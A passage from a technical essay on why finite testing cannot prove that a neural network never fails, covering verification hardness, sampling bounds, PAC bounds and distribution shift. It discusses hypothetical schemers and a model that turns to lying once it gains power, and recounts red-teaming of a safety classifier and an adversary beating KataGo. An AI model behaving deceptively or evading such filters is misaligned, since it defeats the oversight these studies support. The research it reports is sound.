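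It is much harder to tell what a larger network does from its weights. Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network with one hidden layer outputs 0 on every n-bit input. Most computer scientists therefore expect that no method can decide this quickly for every such network. This is a worst-case result, so particular networks may be easy to check.

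### Spikes between the samples

When inputs are continuous, a failure can lie between the tested points. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) ask how many samples are needed to reconstruct an unknown ReLU network to within a given error at every point, knowing only its architecture and a limit on the size of its weights. Their proof uses bump functions, which are zero everywhere except in a small cube. Any placement of m samples leaves an empty cube with sides of about m^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs. A network with a bump in that cube outputs zero on all m samples, so they cannot distinguish it from a network that always outputs zero. Confirming by testing that a network always outputs zero therefore involves the same difficulty as reconstructing it.

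Because the weights are limited, the output cannot rise arbitrarily steeply, so a bump that fits in a narrower gap between samples must also be lower. More samples therefore reduce the largest possible hidden error, but very slowly when the number of inputs, d, is large. For networks with 15 inputs, seven layers of at most 45 units and no weight above 2, guaranteeing an error of at most 1/1024 at every point would require about 10^160 samples, more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The bound holds even if each sample is chosen using the results of earlier ones. If only the average error matters, the required number grows much more slowly, as a power of d instead of exponentially.

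The same pattern appears in ordinary training on a small scale. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, almost 70 times as great. In other experiments, they trained one network to imitate another with random weights, and traced the largest errors to narrow spikes in the original network's output that no sample had hit. These networks had only one or three inputs. The theorem is about the worst case, and Berner and colleagues leave open whether typical networks are equally hard to determine from samples.

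### Property testing

Property testing is a field of computer science that deals in approximate claims rather than exact universal ones. A property tester is an algorithm that reads a small part of an object. It must accept every object that has a given property, and reject every object that is *far* from having it, with a probability of at least two thirds in each case. If an object lacks the property but is close to having it, the tester may accept or reject it.

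The distance between two functions is usually measured as the share of inputs on which their outputs differ. If the property is "no input fails", a function's distance from having the property is its failure rate under uniform sampling. By the rule of three, 3/ε random tests will therefore very probably catch any function at a distance of ε or more. The network with one failing input is at a distance of only 2^-n from a safe one, so a property tester can accept it and still meet the definition.

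Czumaj and Sohler measure distance differently, because their tester reads a network's weights instead of running it. They count a network as far from "always 0" if changing a small share of its weights cannot make it output 0 on almost all inputs. By this measure, a network can be far from "always 0" even though random inputs almost never produce a nonzero output. In their example, one group of input bits pushes the output up, and a second group, twice as large, pushes it down twice as hard per bit. The output is positive only if the first group contains more than twice as many ones as the second, but in a random input the first group usually contains about half as many as the second. With 1,000 bits in the first group and 2,000 in the second, the chance that a random input gives a positive output is below 10^-54. But someone who knows the structure can produce a positive output by setting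 the first group to ones and the second to zeros.

Their tester picks some input and hidden nodes at random and checks the small network they form. The number of weights it reads depends on the permitted error, not on the size of the network. So far this result is only theoretical, because the constants in the proof require samples of several million input nodes, and nobody could check every setting of that many bits by brute force. The tester also shares the limitation of the whole field. It may accept a network with one failing hidden unit among thousands of harmless ones, because setting a single output weight to zero repairs the network, which makes it close to "always 0" in this sense too.

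### Counting functions

Another argument is based on counting the functions that agree with the tests. In the three-bit example, each of the eight inputs either passes or fails, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible records of passes and failures. If five inputs are tested and all pass, eight records remain, one for each combination of results on the other three inputs, and only one of the eight has no failures. With 100-bit inputs and q passes, 2^(2^100 − q) records remain, and only one has no failures. The argument's conclusion is that a network that has passed its tests is almost certainly unsafe somewhere.

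The count is correct, but the last step also assumes that all the remaining records are equally probable. This treats every input as a separate toss of a fair coin. Even after seven of eight inputs had been tested and passed, the chance that the eighth fails would still be one half. Tests would therefore provide no information about untested inputs, not even about how often they fail. Assigning equal probabilities already assumes that nothing links tested inputs to untested ones, and the huge numbers don't support that assumption.

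In the same case, the chance that no input fails depends on which possibilities we assume are equally probable. After five passes, the three untested inputs can contain zero, one, two or three failures. If these four counts are equally probable, the chance is 1/4 instead of 1/8. If the only possibilities are "safe" and "unsafe", and they are equally probable, it is 1/2.

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, gave a well-known version of the argument in the journal *AI & Society* and summarized it for general readers in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025). He argues that the number of functions a large language model could have learned is practically infinite, because the model has more than a trillion adjustable parameters and people can give it endlessly many prompts. Any evidence comes from a tiny subset of the situations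 it might meet. Arvan compares the function of telling humans the truth with the function of telling them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and lying from then on. Both fit all the data from before that date, so he concludes that no research could have told them apart in time. In the journal paper he goes further and concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, however much evidence there is.

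The example resembles a 1950s puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In the puzzle, something is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations fit two incompatible predictions about emeralds first examined later. Arvan's date has now passed, but the example works just as well with a later one.

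Arvan is right that passing tests does not entail good behavior in untested situations. His references to infinity are inaccurate, but this does not affect his conclusion. If a computer stores each of 1.75 trillion parameters in 16 bits, the network has at most 2^(28 trillion) settings. That number is finite and far smaller than 2^(10^500), the number of ways to assign pass or fail to the 10^500 prompts of 100 tokens. Such a network could therefore produce almost none of those assignments. But it takes only about 1,661 bits to single out one prompt among 10^500, so the network has more than enough capacity for a function that fails on exactly one prompt. If that prompt is untested, one such function is enough to show that the entailment fails.

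The claim that no research could tell the two functions apart is harder to defend. A model with fixed weights can respond to the date only if its input contains the date or some sign of it. Testers can write a prompt that gives a later date and describes the model as controlling a power grid. If that prompt were identical to the real one, the model would respond in the same way. But testers do not know exactly what the real input will look like, and a model may respond differently to an imperfect imitation. That difficulty is serious, but it concerns the choice of test inputs and has little to do with the number of functions. Arvan also holds that studying a network's inner workings faces the same obstacle, because it too relies on a limited set of observations. That is true of much of this research, but not of a mathematical proof from the weights.

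The inference from numbers to probability has drawn the most criticism. The online post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of such arguments: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticizes one argument of this form by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. He argues that training is likely to produce "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later, because so many different goals would lead a system to do so. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize to examples they were not trained on.

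One example is a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000, or about 10^430,100,828, ways to assign an answer to every pair. About 10^430,096,561 of these assignments get all 992 training problems right, and the share of those that also get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to calculate. If training picked one of the assignments that fit the training problems at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems, but networks trained on this task do generalize.

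Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad assignments. The experiments trained networks with an added reward for doing badly on held-out examples. Some of the resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on the test data, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training on the same data produced a network with 98.5% test accuracy. It did not find the bad networks, though their weights were often close to those of good ones.

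The step from "most functions that fit the tests are unsafe" to "this network is probably unsafe" works only if we have no reason to expect some functions over others. Training gives us such a reason, which is a strong objection to that step. *do infinite alternatives make ai alignment impossible*, a question on the forum LessWrong, contains a possible reply. The poster accepts that we may assume gravity follows a simple rule, but doubts that we may assume the same of language models, because their learning algorithms can have complex unintended consequences. That may be true, but it is a claim about what training produces, so it needs evidence from trained networks, which a count of functions cannot provide.

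The objection is less useful for establishing a universal claim. The successes that Belrose and Pope describe are all success rates on held-out examples. A network with 98.5% test accuracy still gets 15 in 1,000 test examples wrong, and one with a perfect score on the same examples could still fail on another input. Good training performance also cannot rule out the hidden unit described above. If someone planted a unit that outputs zero on every training example, training on those examples would not remove it, because they provide no signal for changing its weights.

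### When finitely many tests are enough

Testing every input is the simplest way to settle a universal claim. It requires no assumption about how one input relates to another, only that the function gives the same output each time and that the list of inputs is complete. A function of one 32-bit number has 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, inputs, and a computer that runs a million tests a second can test them all in 72 minutes. At a billion tests a second, the 2^54 multiplications that Dijkstra considered hopeless would take about seven months. The method soon becomes impractical, because a function of two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 inputs, which would take 585 years to test at the same speed.

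Larger domains require a premise about the function. Berner and colleagues mention polynomials as a class for which a few samples are enough. If a polynomial in one variable has degree below m, its values at m different points determine it. Suppose an engineer knows that a function is a polynomial of degree at most 2 and finds that it equals 0 at x = 0, 1 and 2. It must then be 0 everywhere, since a nonzero polynomial of that degree has at most two zeros. Without the limit on the degree, this conclusion does not follow, because the cubic x(x − 1)(x − 2) passes the same three tests and equals 6 at x = 3. A fourth test at x = 3 would expose this cubic but not the polynomial x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), and a similar polynomial exists for any finite number of tests. Tests alone therefore cannot prove the limit on the degree, although they can disprove it.

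A similar argument applies to machines with limited memory, even though they accept input sequences of any length. Suppose a machine starts in a fixed state, moves to a next state that depends only on its current state and the next symbol, and shows a warning light whenever it enters a bad state. If it has at most k states, the shortest route to any reachable state never repeats a state, so it takes at most k − 1 symbols. A tester who tries every sequence of k − 1 symbols and watches the light throughout will therefore find a bad state if any sequence leads to one. With two symbols and ten states, 2^9 = 512 tests are enough to show whether any sequence, of any length, leads to a bad state.

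With an eleventh state, the machine could work like a combination lock that turns the light on after one particular sequence of ten symbols, and all 512 tests would still pass. The limit on the number of states therefore has to come from a source other than the tests, such as the circuit diagram. A diagram may not help much, because a device with only 100 bits of memory can have 2^100 states.

For a network with continuous inputs, extending a test result to untested inputs requires a limit on how fast the output can change. A function f has *Lipschitz constant* L if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × dist(x, y) for all inputs x and y, where dist(x, y) is the largest difference in any one coordinate. Suppose the output must stay below 1, L is 2, and a test at x gives 0.8. The output would have to rise by 0.2 to reach 1, which takes a distance of at least 0.1. Every input less than 0.1 away from x in each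 coordinate is therefore safe, even if untested. These inputs fill a cube of side 0.2 centered at x. If neighboring cubes share faces, slightly lower test results, such as 0.79, ensure that the output stays below 1 on those faces too.

With inputs between 0 and 1, five such cubes fit along each side of the input space, so covering it takes 5^d tests, where d is the number of inputs:

| Number of inputs | Tests needed |
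|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 3,125 |
| 15 | about 3 × 10^10 |
| 784 | about 10^548 |

A network with five inputs could pass 3,125 tests in a fraction of a second, and its developer could then state a universal claim about infinitely many combinations of input values. The same premise and reasoning would hold for a network that takes grayscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, a common size in small experiments, but that network has 784 inputs and would need more tests than anyone can run.

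The method also depends on a useful measure of distance. Adding the word "not" to a prompt changes a few characters but may reverse the right answer, so a model that responds correctly must sometimes change its output sharply after a small edit. On strings of bits, any two different inputs are at distance 1 by the measure above, so a small safe cube around a tested input contains no other inputs.

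The steepest slope found by comparing outputs at pairs of tested inputs is only a lower bound on L, because the function may be steeper between them. Berner and colleagues show that every ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant, and they derive an upper bound on it from the size of the weights and the number of layers. Their bound can grow by a constant factor with each layer, so for a deep network it may be far above the true value. If the bound is ten times too high, the side of each cube shrinks to a tenth, and covering even five dimensions takes 100,000 times as many tests.

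## What PAC generalization bounds do and do not guarantee

Some theorems in learning theory apply to inputs a network has never seen, without assuming a Lipschitz constant or any other limit on how the network behaves between tested inputs. A *PAC bound* ("probably approximately correct") guarantees that a function learned from random examples will probably have a low error rate on new examples from the same distribution. A clean test result also supports a claim about the error rate, but a PAC bound can use the training examples as evidence.

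### Valiant's definition

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked when a machine can learn an unknown yes-or-no rule from examples. In the form that is now standard, a class of rules is learnable if some procedure has this property:

> For every ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a number n such that, for every rule in the class and every distribution D, a procedure given n examples from D will, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a function whose error rate under D is at most ε.

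With ε = 0.01, the learned function may be wrong on 1% of the inputs that D produces, and the theorem does not identify which ones. With δ = 0.05, there is a 5% chance of drawing an unrepresentative set of examples, in which case the theorem does not limit the error rate. The error rate also excludes inputs that D never produces, so the function can be wrong on all of them. Valiant used a single parameter for both ε and δ, but noted that separate parameters would be more precise.

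Valiant illustrated the idea with an urn that contains marbles of several types. By his formula, if there are ten types, 2,921 random draws are enough to make it more than 99% likely that any types still unseen make up less than 1% of the marbles. A type that accounts for one marble in a million will probably remain unseen.

A PAC guarantee applies to every distribution D, but D is fixed first, the examples are drawn from it, and the resulting function is probably accurate under that same D. The guarantee does not say that one trained function is accurate under all distributions, which would be a far stronger claim. A function with an error rate of at most 1% under every distribution would make no errors at all, because for any input there is a distribution that always produces that input, and the error rate under it is either 0 or 100%.

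Valiant's own definition included a universal claim. He required that the learned rule never answer "yes" when the true answer is "no", but allowed it to miss a few cases where the true answer is "yes". Suppose a machine with three switches is safe to start when switch 1 is on and switch 3 is off, regardless of switch 2. In the simplest version of Valiant's method, the learner starts with all six possible conditions (each switch on, each switch off) and deletes every condition that a safe example violates. No safe example violates the two true conditions, so they always remain. The learned rule is therefore at least as strict as the true one and never approves an unsafe setting, even one the learner has not seen.

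This conclusion requires knowing that the true rule is a list of conditions on single switches. If the machine were safe only when exactly one of switches 1 and 2 is on, the learner could delete every condition on those switches after two safe examples, and its rule would also approve having both on. The universal part of the guarantee comes from knowing the class of possible rules, as in the earlier example of a polynomial of known degree. Knowing the class helps much less for neural networks, as Berner and colleagues showed for ReLU networks of known size.

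### Counting the functions that training could produce

The simplest PAC bound applies to a network that makes no mistakes on its n training examples. Let H be the finite set of functions that the training procedure could output, and call a function bad if its error rate under D is above ε.

1. A particular bad function gets all n examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn).
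2. H contains at most |H| bad functions, so the probability that any of them gets all n examples right is at most |H| × e^(−εn).
3. This is at most δ when n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With that many examples, the probability that no bad function in H fits them all is at least 1 − δ. In that case, the trained network is not bad, because it fits them all, regardless of how the training procedure chose it.

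The term ln|H| is the price of choosing the function after seeing the examples. For an error rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence, the formula gives:

| What the developer chose using the examples | ln\|H\| | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the network was already fixed) | 0 | about 300 |
| One of 1,000 finished networks | 6.9 | about 990 |
| A 20-token prompt, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 230 | about 23,300 |
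| 1,000 parameters of 8 bits each | 5,545 | about 555,000 |
| A billion parameters of 16 bits each | 1.1 × 10^10 | about 1.1 × 10^12 |

The first row is the rule of three. The second shows why choosing a network by its test results weakens the guarantee. If 1,000 networks each have a failure rate of 1%, and a developer tests them all on 300 inputs, about 49 of them will show no failures by luck. A developer who releases one of those 49 has learned almost nothing about its failure rate from the 300 inputs.

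A held-out test avoids this penalty because the network is fixed before anyone draws the test inputs. A network with a billion parameters therefore needs no more tests than one with a thousand. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) prove in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that the term for the model's size drops out as long as the developer chose the model independently of the evaluation set. A held-out test is usually the better way to find the failure rate if the developer has enough fresh labeled data. PAC bounds are more useful for explaining why a network that fits its training data also works on new data, or when the developer needs every labeled example for training.

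### What it would take to exclude every failure

A PAC bound can establish a universal claim when the input set X is finite and D is uniform. The failure rate is then a multiple of 1/|X|, so a rate below 1/|X| must be zero. A fixed network with one failing input passes n random tests with probability (1 − 1/|X|)^n, or about e^(−n/|X|). This falls to 5% when n = |X| × ln 20, or about 3|X|, which is three times as many tests as checking every input once, as with the HCAS grid.

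After that many draws, about 5% of the inputs remain untested, because each input has about a 5% chance of never being drawn. On the HCAS grid, that would be about 2,700 combinations. For six-token prompts from a vocabulary of 100,000, random sampling would take 3 × 10^30 draws.

If the same examples are also used to train the network, the required number of draws rises to about |X| × (ln|H| + 3). For the HCAS grid and a network with 1,000 eight-bit parameters, this is almost 300 million draws. Each combination would then have appeared more than 5,000 times, and a network that fits all the examples would almost certainly be correct on the whole grid because it had been trained on every combination.

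When D is not uniform, the rarest inputs determine the cost. Excluding a failure at an input with probability r takes about 3/r draws.

### Why the classical bounds were vacuous for deep networks

Researchers call a bound *vacuous* when it is no better than what was known without any data, for example when its upper limit on the error rate is 100% or more. For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters and a million training examples, solving the formula above for ε gives an upper limit of 1.1 million percent, so the bound is vacuous.

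Counting every setting of the parameters is crude, because many settings compute nearly the same function. The classical improvement is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number k such that, for some set of k inputs, H contains a function for every way of labeling them "yes" or "no". For example, the set of rules that answer "yes" above some threshold has a VC dimension of 1, although there are infinitely many thresholds, because these rules can label one number either way but none can answer "yes" to 3 and "no" to 5. The VC dimension hardly helps for neural networks because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, it and similar measures grow with the number of parameters.

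In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks can fit training images whose labels are random. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class H and the number of training errors has to hold for this network too, so it must be vacuous even for a network that learned from correct labels and works well.

Considering only the networks that ordinary training on real data produces does not always give a useful bound. In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter constructed examples where every network that training produced had a low error rate on new data, but a bound on the gap between training error and true error that held for all of them at once was still nearly vacuous. For each trained network, there was another sample, as typical of D as the training sample, on which the network got almost everything wrong. Such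 samples were rare enough to have little effect on the error rate.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, show how far off such bounds can be. They trained two ordinary classifiers, one on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and one on CIFAR10 (small color photographs), with test error rates of 0.50% and 5.84%. A bound based on the size of the weights gave upper limits of about 3 × 10^8% and 4 × 10^21%, respectively.

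### Bounds that depend on the trained network

The derivation above gives every function in H an equal share of δ, the allowed probability of being misled. Nothing requires the shares to be equal. Before seeing the examples, a researcher can give each function h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow a probability of δ × P(h) for being misled by h. For a function that fits all n examples, the bound becomes

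ε = (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n.

A network that already had a large weight now gets a good bound, even if H also contains countless functions that memorize random labels. One way to set the weights is by *description length*. If a code fixed in advance describes h in C bits, its weight can be 2^(−C), and ln(1/P(h)) is C × ln 2. The bound then depends on how far someone can compress the trained network. For a network that makes some training errors, the true error rate exceeds the training error rate by at most about

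√((C × ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend this to a probability distribution Q over networks, where each prediction uses a network drawn at random from Q. The penalty depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from the initial distribution P, which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks h drawn from Q. The guarantee covers the average error rate of the randomly drawn networks, so it does not directly apply to the single network that a developer would normally release.

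In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a neural network by searching for the distribution Q that minimized the PAC-Bayes bound. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for networks of practical size, which were trained on about 1.2 million photographs and then compressed. The paper describes these bounds as far from tight. It estimates that a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would get a sharp bound if it could be compressed to 30 KiB, about a tenth of the size reached in the paper. By the formula above, the penalty is about 27 percentage points at 30 KiB, not far from the actual 20-point gap between training and test accuracy, and 84 points at ten times that size. By 2022, a better compression method had lowered the bound on one ImageNet network's error rate to 40.9%, according to *Non-vacuous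 Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025).

Lotfi and colleagues extended these methods to language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They treated each training document as one example and bounded how badly the model predicts text on average. Getting a non-vacuous bound required compressing the models so heavily that they generated poor text, as *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) notes. That paper treated individual tokens as data points, which gives a far larger n, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

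Another way to keep the description short is to keep the weights fixed and choose only the prompt. The table above shows how much this saves, but 23,300 examples is still a lot, and with 100 examples the same calculation gives a vacuous bound. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore assigns higher prior probability to prompts that are likely to work.

### The best recent results

Bazinet and colleagues obtained bounds for ordinary networks without compressing them or changing how they were trained. They trained a second network, called the surrogate, that is easier to bound. Whenever the original network is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two give different answers. The original's error rate is therefore at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate at which they disagree, and measuring disagreement does not require labels. At 99% confidence, their best bounds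 were 1.79% on MNIST and 17.36% on CIFAR10, about three times the test error rates of 0.50% and 5.84%.

These best results came from training a surrogate on a random subset of the data and checking it on the rest, which is a held-out test of the surrogate. Where labels are available, a direct held-out test gives tighter bounds. Both datasets include 10,000 labeled test images, and the error rates observed on them give upper limits of about 0.7% and 6.4% at the same confidence.

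For language models, bounds on average prediction loss are still loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small. Uniform guessing gives 15.62 bits, and the model's measured loss is 7.37. A loss of 14.84 bits is equivalent to guessing among about 29,000 equally likely tokens, and 7.37 bits to guessing among about 165. For Gemma-2B, a larger model, the bound is 13.60 bits, against 17.97 for uniform guessing and 6.43 measured. With 32,000 data points instead of 200,000, the GPT-2 bound rises to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it exceeds the loss from uniform guessing.

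Zhu and colleagues probably have the tightest results for a model with billions of parameters. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, on tasks where a program can check the answer: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The base model's weights stayed fixed, so only the change to them has to be described. They first trained a large change with reinforcement learning, then trained a much smaller one to imitate the result and rounded each of its numbers to one of five values. The small version kept 84–97% of the larger one's accuracy and was on average 14,796 times as compressible.

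At 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy of the final models and 9 to 51 points above that of the base model. In three of the four areas, with about 440,000 to 500,000 training questions each, the penalty for description length was 7 to 8 points, which by the formula above corresponds to a change of roughly one kilobyte. Describing all four billion weights at 16 bits each would have raised the penalty to about 22,000 points.

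The theorem also covers models that sample their replies. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers used in sampling as a second input, drawn independently of the model, so the guarantee concerns average accuracy over both questions and replies. If a wrong answer counts as the failure, the guarantee limits the average of q(x) under D, in the earlier notation. A single question with a q(x) of 1 barely changes that average.

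The theorem's conditions may not hold. It assumes the base model was fixed independently of the training questions, but many of these come from datasets that were public before the model's release in February 2026. If the model's original training included them, the bound is not strictly valid. Zhu and colleagues stress that the bound applies only when deployment inputs come from the training distribution, and that nobody has shown that much larger models can be compressed equally well without losing accuracy.

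If a future method removed all this slack and always gave the exact failure rate under D, it would still establish only a rate. In the earlier example, adding one ReLU unit to a safe network makes it fail on a single 100-bit input. Under uniform sampling, the modified network's failure rate is 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31), so even a perfectly tight bound would not be zero.

### Robust PAC learning

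One branch of the theory does include a claim about every input in a region. It deals with attackers who make small changes to an input, such as slightly altering the pixels of a photograph, to cause a mistake. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, write U(x) for the set of changed versions of x that the attacker can choose. The *robust error* of a function h is

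E over (x, y) drawn from D of [ max over z in U(x) of 1(h(z) ≠ y) ],

where y is the correct label and 1(h(z) ≠ y) is 1 if h gets z wrong and 0 otherwise. An image x counts as a failure if even one of its changed versions gets the wrong label. A robust error of 1% therefore means that, for 99% of the images drawn from D, the network is right on every image in the neighborhood.

The maximum inside the brackets is a universal claim about one neighborhood, but the expectation outside still averages over the centers x. Neighborhoods around the other 1% of images contain failures, and inputs outside all the neighborhoods don't count. The rule of three applies to neighborhoods as it does to single inputs. If someone shows that a fixed network is right throughout the neighborhoods of 300 randomly drawn images, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of neighborhoods contain a failure.

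Checking even one neighborhood is hard. For a 28-by-28 grayscale image, changing each pixel by at most one brightness level gives up to 3^784, or about 10^374, versions. If an attack finds no mistake among them, one may still exist, so ruling out mistakes requires a proof about the network.

A function with low robust error is also harder to learn than one with low ordinary error. Montasser and colleagues prove that a *proper* learner, which must output a function from the given class, can be unable to achieve low robust error even when the class has a VC dimension of 1 and contains a function with no robust error. In the basic version of their example, all the functions are right at the centers, but each can have its own errors nearby. A function that is right throughout the neighborhoods of the sampled centers may therefore still be wrong near the others. For any number of examples, they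 construct a case in which any proper learner has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

An *improper* learner, which may combine several functions, can succeed for every class with a finite VC dimension. In the basic example, no two functions make an error at the same point, so a majority vote of any three is right everywhere. This is another universal conclusion that comes from knowing the class. The general method also takes a majority vote, but it guarantees only a low robust error under D, and its bound on the number of examples can grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

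Larger neighborhoods bring the guarantee closer to a universal claim. Montasser and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which U(x) is the whole input set X. A function that outputs both labels then has a robust error of 100%, because for any x the attacker can choose an input that gets the label that is wrong for x. The robust error can be zero only if all inputs drawn from D have the same correct label and the function gives that label everywhere. The extreme case makes more sense for a safety property, where the requirement need not depend on x. If it doesn't, the maximum over U(x) is the same for every x, so one sampled input is enough, but evaluating that maximum means establishing whether any input in X fails. With smaller neighborhoods, a universal claim follows if the checked ones together cover X, as the Lipschitz cubes do, but drawing the neighborhoods' centers from D does not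 ensure that they cover X.

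## Inputs that differ from the tests or are chosen to cause failure

The rule of three and the PAC bounds both assume that the inputs a network receives in use come from the same distribution as the tests. Under that assumption, a language model will almost always receive untested inputs (premise 4 of the argument), but few of them will cause a failure. Failures can be far more common if the inputs that cause them appear more often in use than in testing. This can happen by accident, as when new users send different queries, or on purpose, as when an attacker searches for inputs that cause failures.

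### When deployment differs from the tests

Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested on very few snowy drives and sold to someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip. Suppose that one test drive in 1,000 was in snow, and that the car passed all 10,000 randomly drawn test drives. By the rule of three, the failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. But all of those failures could occur in snow. Only 10 in 10,000 drives are snowy, so the car could fail on 3 in 10 snowy drives, and therefore on nearly 3 in 10 of this buyer's trips.

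In general, let D(x) be the probability of input x in testing and D′(x) its probability in deployment. If no input is more than κ times as likely in deployment as in testing, then, summing over the inputs x in the failure set F,

P′(F) = Σ D′(x) ≤ κ × Σ D(x) = κ × P(F).

The failure rate can therefore grow by at most a factor of κ. For the buyer in the snow, κ is 1,000, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3 × 10^-4 to 0.3.

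This is a worst case. If the failures are spread evenly over all kinds of weather, the buyer's failure rate is the same as everyone else's. But the tests cannot rule out the worst case, because only about ten of them took place in snow, and ten tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 3 in 10. To guarantee this buyer a rate of at most 3 in 10,000, the manufacturer could run 10 million drives in the old mix of weather, or 10,000 in snow.

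If the tests included no snow, κ has no finite value and the bound no longer applies. A car that crashed on every snowy drive would have passed the same tests.

Developers rarely know κ. The statement that no input is more than κ times as likely in deployment as in testing is a universal claim, and samples from the two distributions cannot establish it for inputs that appear in neither sample. When testers draw uniformly from a finite set, however, κ cannot exceed the number of inputs in the set, because no probability is greater than 1. For the grid of the HCAS collision-avoidance networks, κ is therefore at most 53,792, whatever encounters the aircraft has. But the resulting bound on the deployment failure rate is useless until there are enough tests without a failure to rule out even a single failing combination.

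Another bound is useful even when deployment includes inputs that the testers never drew, as long as such inputs are rare. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of inputs. The inputs that cause failure form one such set, so the failure rate in deployment is at most the failure rate in testing plus this distance. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's queries are in a language that the tests left out, and the rest follow the test distribution exactly. The distance is then 2%, so a limit of 0.03% on the failure rate in testing becomes a limit of 2.03% in deployment. For the buyer in the snow, the distance is 99.9%, so this bound gives a limit of 99.93%, compared with 30% from the other bound.

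Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one distribution will perform well on another. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, presents a version of their answer, in which the error in the new setting is, with high probability, at most the sum of the lowest error that any classifier of the same class achieves in the old setting, a penalty for learning from a finite sample, the total variation distance between the two input distributions, and the average difference between the correct answers in the two settings. The last term matters if, for example, a new law changes the right answer to a legal question. Ben-David and colleagues also studied how to use a small amount of labeled data from the new distribution. A tester can more simply draw a fresh random sample from deployment, which makes the rule of three valid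 again until the distribution next changes.

### When someone searches for failures

An attacker can choose inputs instead of drawing them at random. If F contains a single input and the attacker finds it, they can send it repeatedly and the network will fail every time. The failure rate p under sampling then determines only how long random guessing would take, about 1/p attempts on average. A *selected input*, one found by searching for an effect, may turn up much sooner, because failures often resemble one another and near misses can guide the search. The earlier network with one hidden failing input offers no such help, but in several trained networks, searching has found failures far more easily than sampling.

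*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) compared how often a classifier failed on random inputs with how quickly people could write inputs that made it fail. The classifier was trained to recognize sentences in which a character gets hurt, so that it could filter the output of a story-writing model. In a random sample of 100,033 story snippets, human labelers found 2,447 injuries, and the classifier missed only two of them, or about one per 50,000 snippets. It missed so few partly because it rejected many snippets, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. Contractors trying to write an injury that the classifier would miss needed 20 minutes on average, or 13 minutes with a software tool.

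Ziegler and colleagues then trained the classifier on failures that people had found and on paraphrases of them. The average time to find a new failure rose to 44 minutes without the tool and 26 minutes with it. The classifier again missed two injuries in the random sample, so sampling did not detect a change that doubled the time attackers needed. The remaining failures seem to have been there from the start, since snippets that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier versions almost as often. They also tended to be milder, with an injury implied instead of described, although the researchers could still find more blatant failures than the contractors did.

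That classifier was small even for 2022. A much stronger system might have fewer failures to find, and the board game Go provides a way to test this. Players take turns placing stones and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time, learned mostly by playing against itself and far surpasses the best human players. Before each move it explores possible continuations, and the number of *visits* measures how many it examines.

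In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) assumed that KataGo had weak spots, because nobody can compute perfect play in Go, and wanted to know how hard they were to find. They trained an adversary program in games against a fixed copy of KataGo and let it learn only from its own moves. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

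The adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to play well beyond human strength. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

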